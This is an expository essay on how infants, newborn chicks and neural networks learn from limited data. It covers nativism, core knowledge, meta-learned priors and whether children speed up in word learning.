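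Speech to children is well suited to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Innateness and Language*, Tomasello reports that children hear 5,000 to 7,000 utterances a day, and that about 45% of mothers' utterances to young children begin with one of 17 words, such as "what" or "you".

On this account, children use meaning to form the question correctly. A child who understands "the boy who can swim" knows that the whole phrase refers to one person, just as "he" does. She can already turn "he is happy" into "is he happy?", so she puts the longer phrase where "he" was and gets "is the boy who can swim happy?" She never considers moving "can" out of the phrase, because that would break up the description of the boy. Nativists can reply that this account assumes what it should explain, which is that children expect units of meaning to be units of grammar. But that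 expectation is much less specific than a rule about auxiliaries.

### What language models add to the dispute

A language model has no inborn grammar, so it can show what a general learner gets from text alone. In early studies, networks trained on artificial sentences failed to learn yes-or-no questions, while networks trained on huge internet corpora did well. Yedetore and colleagues describe these results in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), and their own networks, trained on speech to children, also failed.

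Yang and colleagues went further and deleted from their child-like training text every sentence that directly showed the right rule. This made almost no difference: after 50 million words, the networks chose the correct question 53.8% of the time without those sentences and 54.1% with them, where guessing gives 50%. They did better on a different family of rules, which includes the one that forbids "who did he trust Jack after seeing?". With the direct examples of those rules removed, they scored 72% after 50 million words, so they must have learned a lot from related sentences.

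More text does help with questions. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words, scored 79%, and GPT-5.4 scores above 90% on every part of the test. A general learner can therefore acquire the rule without inborn grammar, which undermines step 4. But GPT-2 was trained on about 200 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, and it still got about a fifth of the items wrong. Something in children lets them learn the rule from far fewer words. It could be a bias about grammar or an understanding of what sentences mean, which these networks lacked and which Tomasello's account depends on.

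The case for a specific bias is weaker for the sounds of language. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews networks that learn from recorded speech, sometimes with images, by predicting input they have not yet received. These networks learn many aspects of speech without strong built-in assumptions about language.

### Core knowledge

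Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, has proposed that infants start with a few separate systems, which she calls core knowledge. Each system deals with one kind of thing, and many other animals have these systems too.

The system for objects treats them as solid, connected bodies that move along continuous paths and continue to exist when out of sight. The system for agents picks out things that move by themselves and pursue goals. Some researchers think it also includes a preference for those who help others. *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion* describes how newborn babies and newly hatched chicks are drawn to face-like patterns and to the movements of living things. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that had never seen a face still preferred faces to other things, and then came to prefer the kind of face they saw most, whether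 human or monkey.

Szabó and colleagues (2022) explain that number involves two systems. One tracks a few individual objects at a time, and the other estimates larger quantities. The second depends on ratio, so telling 8 from 16 is about as easy as telling 16 from 32. *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions* (Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues, 2024) reports that newly hatched chicks could tell sets of flashing dots apart when one set had three times as many dots as the other, even though the size and spacing of the dots kept changing.

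The system for space represents the shape of the surroundings. In 1994, Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room while toddlers watched, then turned the toddlers round until they lost their bearings. The toddlers searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the long and short walls on the same sides, about equally often. They did so even when one wall was blue, which was enough to distinguish the two corners.

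Critics accept most of these findings but doubt that explaining them requires innate knowledge. A newborn who looks at anything that speeds up by itself will see a lot of people and animals, and could learn what agents are by watching them. *I like the way you move* describes this as an open controversy in the perception of living things. The answer matters for machines because a preference for certain motions would be far easier to build in than a concept of an agent.

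### What looking times can show

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In the usual method, called violation of expectation, an infant sees two similar events, one of them physically impossible. Researchers infer that infants are surprised if they look longer at the impossible event.

Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published the classic example in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen, hinged to the table like a drawbridge, swing back and forth through a half-circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full half-circle, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with that movement.

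Babies don't search for hidden objects until they are eight or nine months old, and Jean Piaget, the founder of the field, had concluded from this that younger babies don't understand that the objects still exist. The drawbridge result suggests that younger babies do understand this but can't yet plan a search.

In 1992, Karen Wynn used the same method to study number. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Wynn interpreted this as simple addition, but keeping track of two hidden objects would be enough to explain the result.

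Sceptics have simpler explanations for many of these results. One is that babies look longer at the full swing because it contains more movement, which they like. Baillargeon tested this in 1987 with no box in the way and found no preference for the full swing. But Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that babies of five and a half months tended to look longer at it whether or not it was possible. Another explanation is that infants who are not yet bored may prefer what is familiar, which can produce the same pattern. Total looking time can also hide responses. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites studies that detected these hidden responses from where infants looked or when their pupils widened.

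Even if we accept the results, they cannot show that an expectation is inborn, because a five-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours to watch things disappear behind other things.

### Raising chicks in artificial worlds

To separate inborn expectations from early learning, researchers have to control everything an animal sees from birth. They can do this with chickens, which walk within a day of hatching and become attached to the first moving object they see, a process called imprinting.

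Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each in a chamber whose walls were screens. For four days, each chick saw a single virtual object, and nothing ever passed in front of it. In the tests, the object moved behind one of two barriers. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct barrier during the first minute. In a harder test, a barrier slid over the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight still went to the correct place.

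Another eight chicks watched the object go behind barriers thousands of times. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the other barrier, as if it had teleported. These chicks still searched where the object had disappeared, like the four that had seen normal motion.

Each experiment used only eight chicks, though each chick completed hundreds of trials. A chick could also pass the teleporting test by going where it last saw the object. The sliding barrier results are harder to explain that way, and on balance the experiments are strong evidence that chicks don't need to have seen objects being hidden to expect hidden objects to persist. Experience still matters, since chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped about were later worse at finding hidden objects.

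Other abilities that look inborn may be learned very quickly. Justin Wood raised 35 chicks, each with one object that turned through only 60 degrees, and found that they recognised it from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, 2024) later trained neural networks on the images a virtual animal would see as it moved around a copy of the chicks' chamber. After 10,000 images, five kinds of network could tell the object from an unfamiliar one 69% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

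Built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other. An untrained 34-layer network scored 76%, because its design treats neighbouring parts of an image as related, and the best training method added only about 4 points. A 10-layer network scored 60% untrained and 89% after training. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, since the researchers used labelled images of both objects to read out the networks' answers, while the chicks got no labels.

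The chicks may not have learned from less data, either. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that the brain learns from a new prediction error every tenth of a second. At that rate, a chick awake twelve hours a day would have about 3 million chances to learn in a week. In the 2024 study, the best network stopped improving at around 20,000 images.

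Machines did worse when they had to act for themselves. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Pak, Lee and colleagues raised reinforcement-learning agents in virtual chambers. The agents developed something like imprinting, but they tended to recognise the object only from familiar views, whereas almost all the chicks also recognised it from new ones.

### Learning before birth

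An ability that an animal has at birth may still have been learned. Before the eyes open, bursts of activity called retinal waves sweep across the retina and help to organise the visual system.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, 2026) trained networks on up to 160,000 frames of simulated waves. The networks were trained to produce similar representations for images close together in time, and nothing about edges, shapes or objects was built in. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later layers to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features.

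This makes the two camps' positions harder to tell apart. The organisation came from learning, which supports the empiricists, but genes build the retina that produces the waves, so evolution has in effect supplied both the learner and its training data. Wood and colleagues suggest that the waves could also explain why chicks expect objects to persist, since each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. Nobody has yet shown that a network trained only on waves can pass the hiding tests that chicks pass.

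### Video models that learn about objects

If a network with no built-in rules about objects can learn them from video, infants might not need core knowledge of objects either. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta, could learn such rules. During training, the program hides part of a video and V-JEPA predicts a list of numbers that summarises the missing part. Because it doesn't have to predict the exact pixels, it can ignore details like the flicker of leaves.

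The researchers then tested V-JEPA the way infants are tested, by showing it pairs of possible and impossible videos, such as one where a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again and one where it never does. They used the network's prediction error as the measure of surprise, and counted a pair as correct if the error was higher for the impossible video. The main model was correct on 98% of pairs in a test called IntPhys. It did worse on two other tests (66% and 62%), and smaller versions of the model were close to chance on collisions and on whether solid things can pass through each other.

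A version trained on 128 hours of video, about 13 days of an infant's waking life, still scored above 70% on every property tested with IntPhys. But the program replayed those hours about 2,000 times, for a total of 30 years of video.

The results were much worse on IntPhys 2, a harder test with moving cameras and realistic shadows, on which people score 96%. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, recordings from cameras worn by three young children, and compared this version with others.

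| Training video | Unique hours | At ten waking hours a day | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of online tutorials | 128 | 13 days | 54% |
| Three children's head cameras | 472 | 47 days | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2's mixture of internet video | 1.73 million | 474 years | 52% |

Since guessing gives 50%, neither adding video nor making it more child-like made a real difference. The tutorial model in the first row did well on the original IntPhys, so its success there depended heavily on the simpler scenes. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner also needs to know its own movements, which the recordings don't include.

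Some of V-JEPA's apparent successes are accidents. Xu and Cai checked whether its prediction error rises where and when the impossible event happens. They tested 150 pairs of videos on a version partway through training on BabyView, the larger collection of head-camera footage. It got 66 pairs right by total error, but in 19 of those, its error at the impossible event was lower than at the same point in the possible video. For continuous motion, the SAYCam model's score fell from about 80% to 54% when they counted error only in the relevant part of the image. An infant might likewise look longer at an impossible event for some reason other than its impossibility.

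A different design has done better with children's video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of waking life. The network is given all of one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and it predicts the rest of the second frame. To do that, it has to take the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the visible patches of the second. The researchers can then test how it groups things into objects by changing its input. If they shift one patch of a cup and the network predicts that the handle will move too, it is treating cup and handle as one object.

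The network scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates things. It also judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw them only once and roughly in order of the child's age, so this performance didn't require thousands of replays.

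The physics test is easy, though. The network passes an item if its prediction is closer to the real outcome than a picture in which nothing has moved, and it is shown where the hand ends up. The test also leaves out hidden objects, because the network sees only two frames at a time. So the test shows that a few weeks of a child's video can teach a network a lot about visible objects, but not whether the network can keep track of hidden ones, which is what the drawbridge and chick experiments were meant to test.

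The model has inborn parts too. Aw and colleagues built in the procedures that extract objects and depth from its predictions, and they suggest that evolution may have wired similar ones into the brain. They call this a form of "architectural nativism", in which the methods are inborn and the knowledge is learned.

### How much the genome could specify

Little of the human genome's 750 megabytes is specific to the brain. Only 1 or 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and most genes active in the brain are also active elsewhere in the body.

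A brain has about 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections. Identifying the neuron a connection leads to takes about 36 bits, since 2³⁶ is roughly 69 billion. A list of one trillion connections would fill 4.5 terabytes, 6,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to store a finished brain, or to store detailed knowledge as a trained network does, in billions of individually adjusted weights.

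For language, the limit is tighter. Chimpanzees don't acquire grammar, and their genome differs from ours at about 35 million single letters, plus some longer insertions and deletions. A compressed list of the single-letter differences would take up roughly 40 megabytes, and most of those differences probably do nothing.

This rules out an inborn encyclopedia, but not Chomsky's proposal or Spelke's, because a useful expectation can take very little information to specify. Picking 16 rules out of a million takes at most 320 bits, or 40 bytes, because each rule needs a 20-bit number. It is harder to explain how a gene, which makes a protein, could lead to an expectation about auxiliaries or hidden objects. The route from genes is easier to see for some other things that speed up learning.

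Genes can determine the general layout of the brain, such as which areas receive input from the eyes, without specifying each connection. They can also set the learning rule. In many brain circuits, a connection grows stronger when one neuron fires just before the next, which favours patterns that are continuous in time. Genes can also supply drives, such as a liking for faces. A newborn with this drive will see thousands of faces, and a crude template of two dark spots above a third may be enough to start her looking at them.

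Genes also control when the brain learns. Parts of it learn easily during critical periods and largely stop changing afterward. Wood and colleagues speculate that this is why thousands of teleporting objects had no effect on their chicks, and that the expectation was already fixed before the chicks hatched.

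## Can a network be given such expectations before it meets any language?

A compact expectation would fit in the genome, and engineers have found several ways to put one into a machine. They can write it in by hand, train a network on thousands of invented problems until it gets better at learning new ones, or train it first on artificial data that resembles language in some way. Depending on the method and the task, these approaches have reduced the data needed by between a few per cent and more than 99.9%. The largest reductions come from expectations that suit only a narrow range of tasks.

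### How much data an expectation saves

Learning theory has a standard formula for a learner who picks one rule from a finite set. Suppose the set contains |H| rules, one of them is right, the examples come at random, and the learner picks any rule that fits them all. The learner wants to be confident, with at most a probability *d* of being unlucky, that the chosen rule will fail on no more than a fraction *e* of new cases. The following number of examples is enough:

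m = (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

To see why, take a rule that fails more than a fraction *e* of the time. It fits one random example with probability at most 1 − e, and *m* examples with probability at most (1 − e)^m, which is no more than exp(−em). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all *m* examples is at most |H| × exp(−em). Setting this equal to *d* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

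If *e* and *d* are both 0.05, the learner needs 476 examples to choose among 2³⁰ rules, or about a billion. If a prior cuts the set to 2¹⁰ rules, or about a thousand, the learner needs 199. The prior has ruled out all but one in a million of the candidates, yet the learner still needs over 40% as many examples. This is because about 14 examples are enough to halve the number of bad rules remaining, however many there are. A prior that halves the set in advance, removing one bit of uncertainty, therefore saves only about 14 examples. To cut the data a thousandfold, a prior would have to remove about 99.9% of the bits.

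A prior can also favour some rules without excluding the rest. Then ln(1/p) replaces ln|H|, where *p* is the probability the learner initially gave the right rule. A rule with an initial probability of one in a thousand takes about as many examples to learn as one of a thousand equally likely rules.

The formula is a poor guide to large networks. A network with 300 million weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 4.8 billion possible settings, so by the formula it would need 67 billion independent examples. Networks of that size learn useful things from far fewer. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that the same image networks that generalise well from correct labels can also memorise a training set with random labels. We can therefore infer little about how much data a network needs from the number of rules it could represent. Which rules training reaches first matters more,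 and that depends partly on the network's starting weights.

### Evolution as an outer loop

Meta-learning trains a network on many different problems so that it can learn a new one from few examples. One version of it looks for good starting weights, using one loop inside another:

1. Pick a problem at random, such as an invented language, and copy the network's starting weights.
2. Train the copy on some sentences of that language. This is the inner loop.
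3. Test the copy on other sentences of the same language.
4. Change the original starting weights in the direction that would have helped the copy do better on the test. This is the outer loop.
5. Throw the copy away and start again with another language.

The inner loop corresponds to a lifetime and the outer loop to evolution. As in evolution, the next generation does not inherit what the copy learned and is affected only by how well the copy learned it. The main difference is that the outer loop calculates which change would help, whereas evolution tries random changes and keeps the ones that work.

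Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, imitated evolution more closely. They trained networks to learn the attributes of a set of animals and plants, chose the best learners as parents, and gave the offspring their parents' initial weights with random mutations. A network without this ancestry needed 1,597 passes over the data to master the task, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before training, the evolved networks did no better than their ancestors, so selection made them quicker to learn without giving them the answers. The journal *eLife* called the evidence incomplete. Every generation trained on the same task, so we don't know whether these networks would learn other tasks quickly.

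### A preference for simple languages

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) used the two loops to give a network a preference for simple languages. Each language is a set of letter strings that follow a rule, such as "an A, then one or more Cs, then F or B", which gives ACF, ACCB and so on. A generator built 25,000 such rules from a few operations, such as joining, choosing and repeating, and produced short rules more often than long ones. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory after each one.

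McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages from an earlier study by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, whose program searches for short rules that fit the examples. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the program to reach the same level. The LSTM with meta-learned starting weights performed nearly as well as the program and learned each language in at most five minutes, while the program sometimes took a week. When they left the repeating operation out of the training languages, the network did worse on languages that depend on it, which is what we would expect if it had learned the intended prior. The prior is compact, since the code that generates all the training languages takes up only 21 kilobytes.

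The benefit nearly disappeared on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of network on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children and measured perplexity, a standard measure of how well a network predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The ordinary network scored 19.75 and the meta-trained one 19.66, an improvement of about half a per cent.

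A prior should help most when data are scarce, and to some extent it did. In their 2023 preprint, McCoy and Griffiths reported that the prior lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 in a small network trained on about 270,000 words, or what a child hears in two weeks. But the pattern was uneven, and large networks with little data gained hardly anything. The invented languages had at most ten symbols, while the English text had a vocabulary of 17,096 words, so the network probably needed a fair amount of English just to adapt.

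In a comment on the paper, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network has no prior. A learner with a prior keeps weighing it against the data, however long it studies them. McCoy and Griffiths' network only has a good starting point, and its training ended after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained it for 55 passes, its error on new strings rose in many of the languages, which means it had begun to memorise its examples.

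They also tested it on a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network ended strings at the right point for up to 38 As and got every longer string wrong. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's program finds the rule itself, which works for any number of As. McCoy and Griffiths had missed the network's failure on longer strings because their score covered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which were in the network's training data.

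Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training gives a network useful mechanisms rather than a general preference for simplicity. They found that meta-training on one well-chosen language can help as much as meta-training on 5,000. A network can hardly learn a general preference for simplicity from a single language, but it can learn to count, which is useful in many other languages. If they are right, evolution might also have sped up language learning by supplying a few useful mechanisms, without any expectations about grammar itself.

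### Learning a language without changing any weights

McCoy and Griffiths' network changes its weights whenever it learns a language. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) present the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), which learns a language only in context. They trained it on artificial sequences and then gave it real text with its weights frozen.

Each training sequence comes from its own small random program, which tracks 8 to 32 numbers. Each number changes by a random formula that depends on a few of the others, plus a little noise. Some numbers change at every step, and others only every second, fourth or eighth step or even less often, which links distant parts of the sequence. The program rounds eight of the numbers to 0 or 1 and outputs them as one byte, the unit in which computers store text. With suitable settings, the output has some of the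 statistics of real writing, such as a few very common symbols and many rare ones.

PFLM trained on 150 billion of these bytes, with no "language" repeated. Memorising any of them would have been useless, so it had to learn to predict the rest of a sequence from its start. This is meta-learning too, but here the inner loop happens within the prompt.

On Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, PFLM's error started at 8 bits a byte, the same as random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. Some of that spread comes from the writing systems, since an English letter takes up one byte and a Chinese character three. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, about as many as an average child hears in eleven days.

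The model also learned to continue a count and to judge which of two three-digit numbers was larger. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. Infants and chicks show a similar dependence on ratio, but PFLM shows it without a built-in number system, so the effect alone is weak evidence that a number system is inborn.

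PFLM still predicts text much less well than ordinary language models do. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, needed about 0.66 bits to encode each byte of English Wikipedia, although its training data probably included much of that text. A lot of PFLM's progress also requires no special prior. On six other kinds of data, including computer code, music and DNA, its error was only 6% to 15% lower than that of PPMd, a compression program that starts from nothing and counts which characters follow which.

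Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich didn't test grammar, and a model can greatly reduce its error per byte by learning only spelling and common words. Their model also can't keep learning for as long as a child does. It trained on sequences of up to a million bytes, while the words a five-year-old has heard would fill about 170 million.

### Practising on moving patterns

An artificial prior can serve as a warm-up for ordinary training rather than a replacement. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours' states. In this paper, the grid is 12 by 12, each cell has one of ten states, and a small random network serves as the rule. The language model sees a series of grids, coded as tokens, and has to predict what comes next. Every series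 follows a different rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

After 164 million tokens of this, the researchers trained the model on text, mathematics or computer code in the usual way. Counting the warm-up tokens, it reached the final score of a model without the warm-up 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. In most tests it also ended with a perplexity 4% to 6% lower (6% is about 0.09 bits per token). The effect on reasoning was small. Given 32 attempts at each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, the model solved 37.9%, compared with 36.6% without the warm-up.

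A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of real text helped less than the automata, though it was ten times as long. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words often occur together, while the automata require it to infer a hidden rule from the start. Evidence from inside the network supports this. Most of the benefit vanished when they reset the attention layers, which determine what earlier tokens the model draws on. Warmed-up models also had 22 times as many attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, a step towards copying what came after it. In-context learning seems to depend heavily on such units.

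This is the most practical of the artificial priors, because it improves ordinary language models and the data cost almost nothing to make. But it would do little to close the data gap. If the best speed-up held for DeepSeek's model, the ratio for a five-year-old would fall from 710,000 to about 440,000. Nobody knows whether the speed-up would hold, since the largest test used a model with 3 billion weights and 98 billion tokens of text.

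### Writing the theory in by hand

The networks described so far had to learn their expectations from artificial data. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) wrote expectations directly into EMPA, a game-playing program. Under these expectations, which resemble Spelke's core knowledge, the world consists of objects of various kinds, some of which move by themselves and may chase or avoid others. Things happen only when objects touch, and objects of the same kind always behave alike. A game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

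These assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games with ten kinds of object, and EMPA initially assigns them all equal probability. With *e* and *d* at 0.05, the formula above gives about 1,800 random examples for a set that large. EMPA often finished a game in fewer than 1,000 steps. It observes several objects at each step, and it plans its moves to touch things whose effects it hasn't yet learned.

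Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. All objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. Players scored higher by completing more levels in fewer steps. EMPA came within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the games, and beat it on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a network that learns by trial and error without these assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and never completed a third.

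Some people see this as strong evidence that human speed comes mainly from priors, since a well-known inference method matched that speed once it had the right expectations. Others object that EMPA is not a neural network, so its results don't show whether networks would learn as fast with the same expectations. The comparison also favours EMPA in two ways. It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it never has to learn to see. And the games are written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the right answer was usually among the candidates.

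EMPA needs planned exploration as well as knowledge of the possible rules. When the researchers replaced that exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed about as many games as Double DQN did.

Such systems have not scaled well. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) explain that EMPA's language can describe little beyond what happens when objects collide, and that researchers usually must design a new set of possible theories for each new kind of task. A broader language could express so many theories that searching them could take impossibly long. Planning is also slow, because the program has to simulate every move it considers.

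Their own system, TheoryCoder, uses a language model to search for a program. The model writes Python code that predicts what each action will do, and rewrites it when a prediction fails. Python can describe almost any game, and the model can propose a likely program without checking billions of alternatives. TheoryCoder did much better than language models that planned their moves directly, including on the puzzle game Baba Is You, although the researchers still supplied general concepts such as "move to". In a follow-up, *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), agents build up such concepts themselves. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines many small programs written by language models into one model of a game, and learned to predict the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations.

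These agents need little experience of a new game, but the language models behind them were already trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about video games. A child has no such body of text to learn from, so these systems do not explain how people form equally useful theories from so much less.

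## Do children get better at learning as they go, and do networks?

The comparisons so far have counted every word a child hears equally, whatever her age. But Frank (2026) argues that children learn more from each additional word as they grow older, and that language models don't. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and say it the next day.

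### Buckets and drops

Psychologists often compare learning a word to filling a bucket. Each time the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full, she knows the word. Harder words have bigger buckets. Frank's version of this model lets the size of the drops change with age. If *P* is the probability that a child says a particular word at an age of *t* months, then:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + κ ln(t / 18) − d

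*a* is the child's ability at 18 months, *d* is the difficulty of the word, and the exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. The odds of saying the word, P / (1 − P), grow in proportion to *t* to the power κ. Children of this age hear roughly the same amount of speech every month, so age can stand in for the number of drops. If κ is 1, every drop counts the same and twice as many drops give twice the odds, while a κ above 1 means later drops count for more.

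Suppose a child has a 5% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. By 24 months, that chance rises to 6.6% if κ is 1 and to 62% if κ is 12.

Frank fitted the formula to five sets of records, covering 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. On at least three occasions, each child's parents had marked the words the child said on a checklist. The average κ in each set was between 10.6 and 13.3. A model with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse, and implied that children learn the words on the checklist at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years.

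In 2007, Bob McMurray pointed out that toddlers' vocabularies would take off even if children learned the same amount each time they heard a word. This happens as long as there are few very easy words and many moderately hard ones, because children then learn many words at about the same time. Fast vocabulary growth is therefore not enough to show that children get better at learning, so Frank looked at how steeply the chance of saying each individual word rises.

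### The same measurement on networks

To compare networks with children, Frank trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of transcripts of children's conversations, about as many words as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well the network predicted each of 609 common words during training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's progress. The steepness of these curves, which is in the same units as κ, had a median of 1.16, and half of the words fell between 0.93 and 1.46. Separate networks trained on larger and larger samples of the transcripts also showed no sign of acceleration.

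A scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size or training data grows, describes the same pattern. For these networks it was:

error = E + B / D^0.32

*D* is the number of words, *E* is the error that no amount of training would remove, and *B* is a constant. Each doubling of the data removes about 20% of the error above *E*, whether the network goes from 1 million words to 2 million or from 10 million to 20 million. By a similar calculation, children gain a larger share as they get older.

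### What the exponent leaves open

Frank acknowledges that the evidence comes from parents' reports and from how well a curve fits them. Nobody has altered how children learn and then measured whether κ changes. The reports also partly measure how well a child can talk. Babies understand some common nouns by six to nine months, long before they can say them, so many of the thousands of times a toddler hears "book" come before she is able to say it.

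Taken literally, the exponent is also hard to believe, because with κ at 12, hearing a word at 36 months would be worth about 2,000 times as much as hearing it at 18 months. Equal drops can also produce a steep curve. If a bucket takes 50 equal drops to fill, and they arrive at random, the child's odds of saying the word rise about as steeply around the time it fills as they would with κ at 11. In Frank's model with κ at 1, the odds rise much more gradually because they are only proportional to the number of drops. A high κ could therefore mean that later drops are bigger, that children start saying a word quite suddenly once they have heard it enough, or both.

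This also affects the comparison with GPT-2. Parents either mark a word or leave it blank, while a network's probability for a word can rise gradually throughout training. Frank checked that fitting the same type of curve to both gives the same result, but the measures still differ.

This problem has less effect on his estimates of how often children hear each word before learning it. For nouns, the number was much lower for words learned later, and age accounted for 38% of the variation, compared with only 7% for verbs. Some of this decline must come from the choice of words, since a rare noun that takes thousands of repetitions to learn is unlikely to be on a checklist for toddlers. Children probably do become faster learners, but we can't tell how much faster from a κ of 12.

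### Growing up

Children may get better at learning partly because their brains mature. In the 1990s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier and colleagues taught babies to move a mobile by kicking, or a toy train by pressing a lever. Two-month-olds remembered what to do for a day or two, and 18-month-olds for about 13 weeks. Children also become quicker at recognising words. Anne Fernald and colleagues found in 1998 that 15-month-olds took about a second to look at the picture that matched a word, while two-year-olds took about two thirds of a second. A child who is still working out "dog" may miss the next word, so a faster listener gets more from the same sentence.

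An ordinary language model has nothing like this. It has the same number of weights at the end of training as at the start, and it processes each token in the same way.

Maturation and experience are hard to separate because children normally get both at once. Jesse Snedeker and colleagues came close in 2007 by studying 27 preschoolers whom American families had adopted from China. In learning English, these children went through the same early stages as babies, with mostly nouns and very short sentences, but faster. Being older evidently helped, though they had also learned a good deal of Chinese before they were adopted.

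### Learning what names usually depend on

Children may also learn rules that make later words easier to learn. When a child hears "cup" for a blue plastic cup, the word could refer to blue things, plastic things, things of that size or things of that shape. If she already expects names to go with shape, which psychologists call the shape bias, one example may be enough. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes how this bias grows with the number of nouns a child knows, but that doesn't show which causes which.

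In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested this by teaching the bias early. Eight 17-month-olds came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and learned four made-up names, such as "wif" and "zup". Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in colour, material and size. The experimenter named the objects while playing with the child, and also brought out an object with a different shape, said it was not a "wif", and put it away.

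Afterwards, the trained children heard new names for objects they had never seen. They applied these names to other objects of the same shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for eight untrained children and 33% expected from guessing. According to their parents, the trained children also learned an average of 41.4 new object names outside the laboratory over eight weeks, compared with 13.8 for the untrained children. The two groups didn't differ in how many other words they learned.

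The trained children's parents might have started naming more things at home, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment in which all 24 children came in and played. One group repeated the original training. Another played with the same objects without hearing any names, and a third learned names that went with colour or texture. Only the first group developed a general shape bias, and they were soon learning object names faster than the others.

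This is the most direct evidence that learning some words makes children better at learning others, but each group had only eight children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) used a similar design to teach 12 infants that objects with the same function, such as cutting Play-Doh, share a name. The infants learned this and applied it to new objects, yet their vocabularies grew no faster than those of 12 untrained infants. The researchers suggest this was because the untrained infants already tended to rely on shape, which works about as well for most everyday objects.

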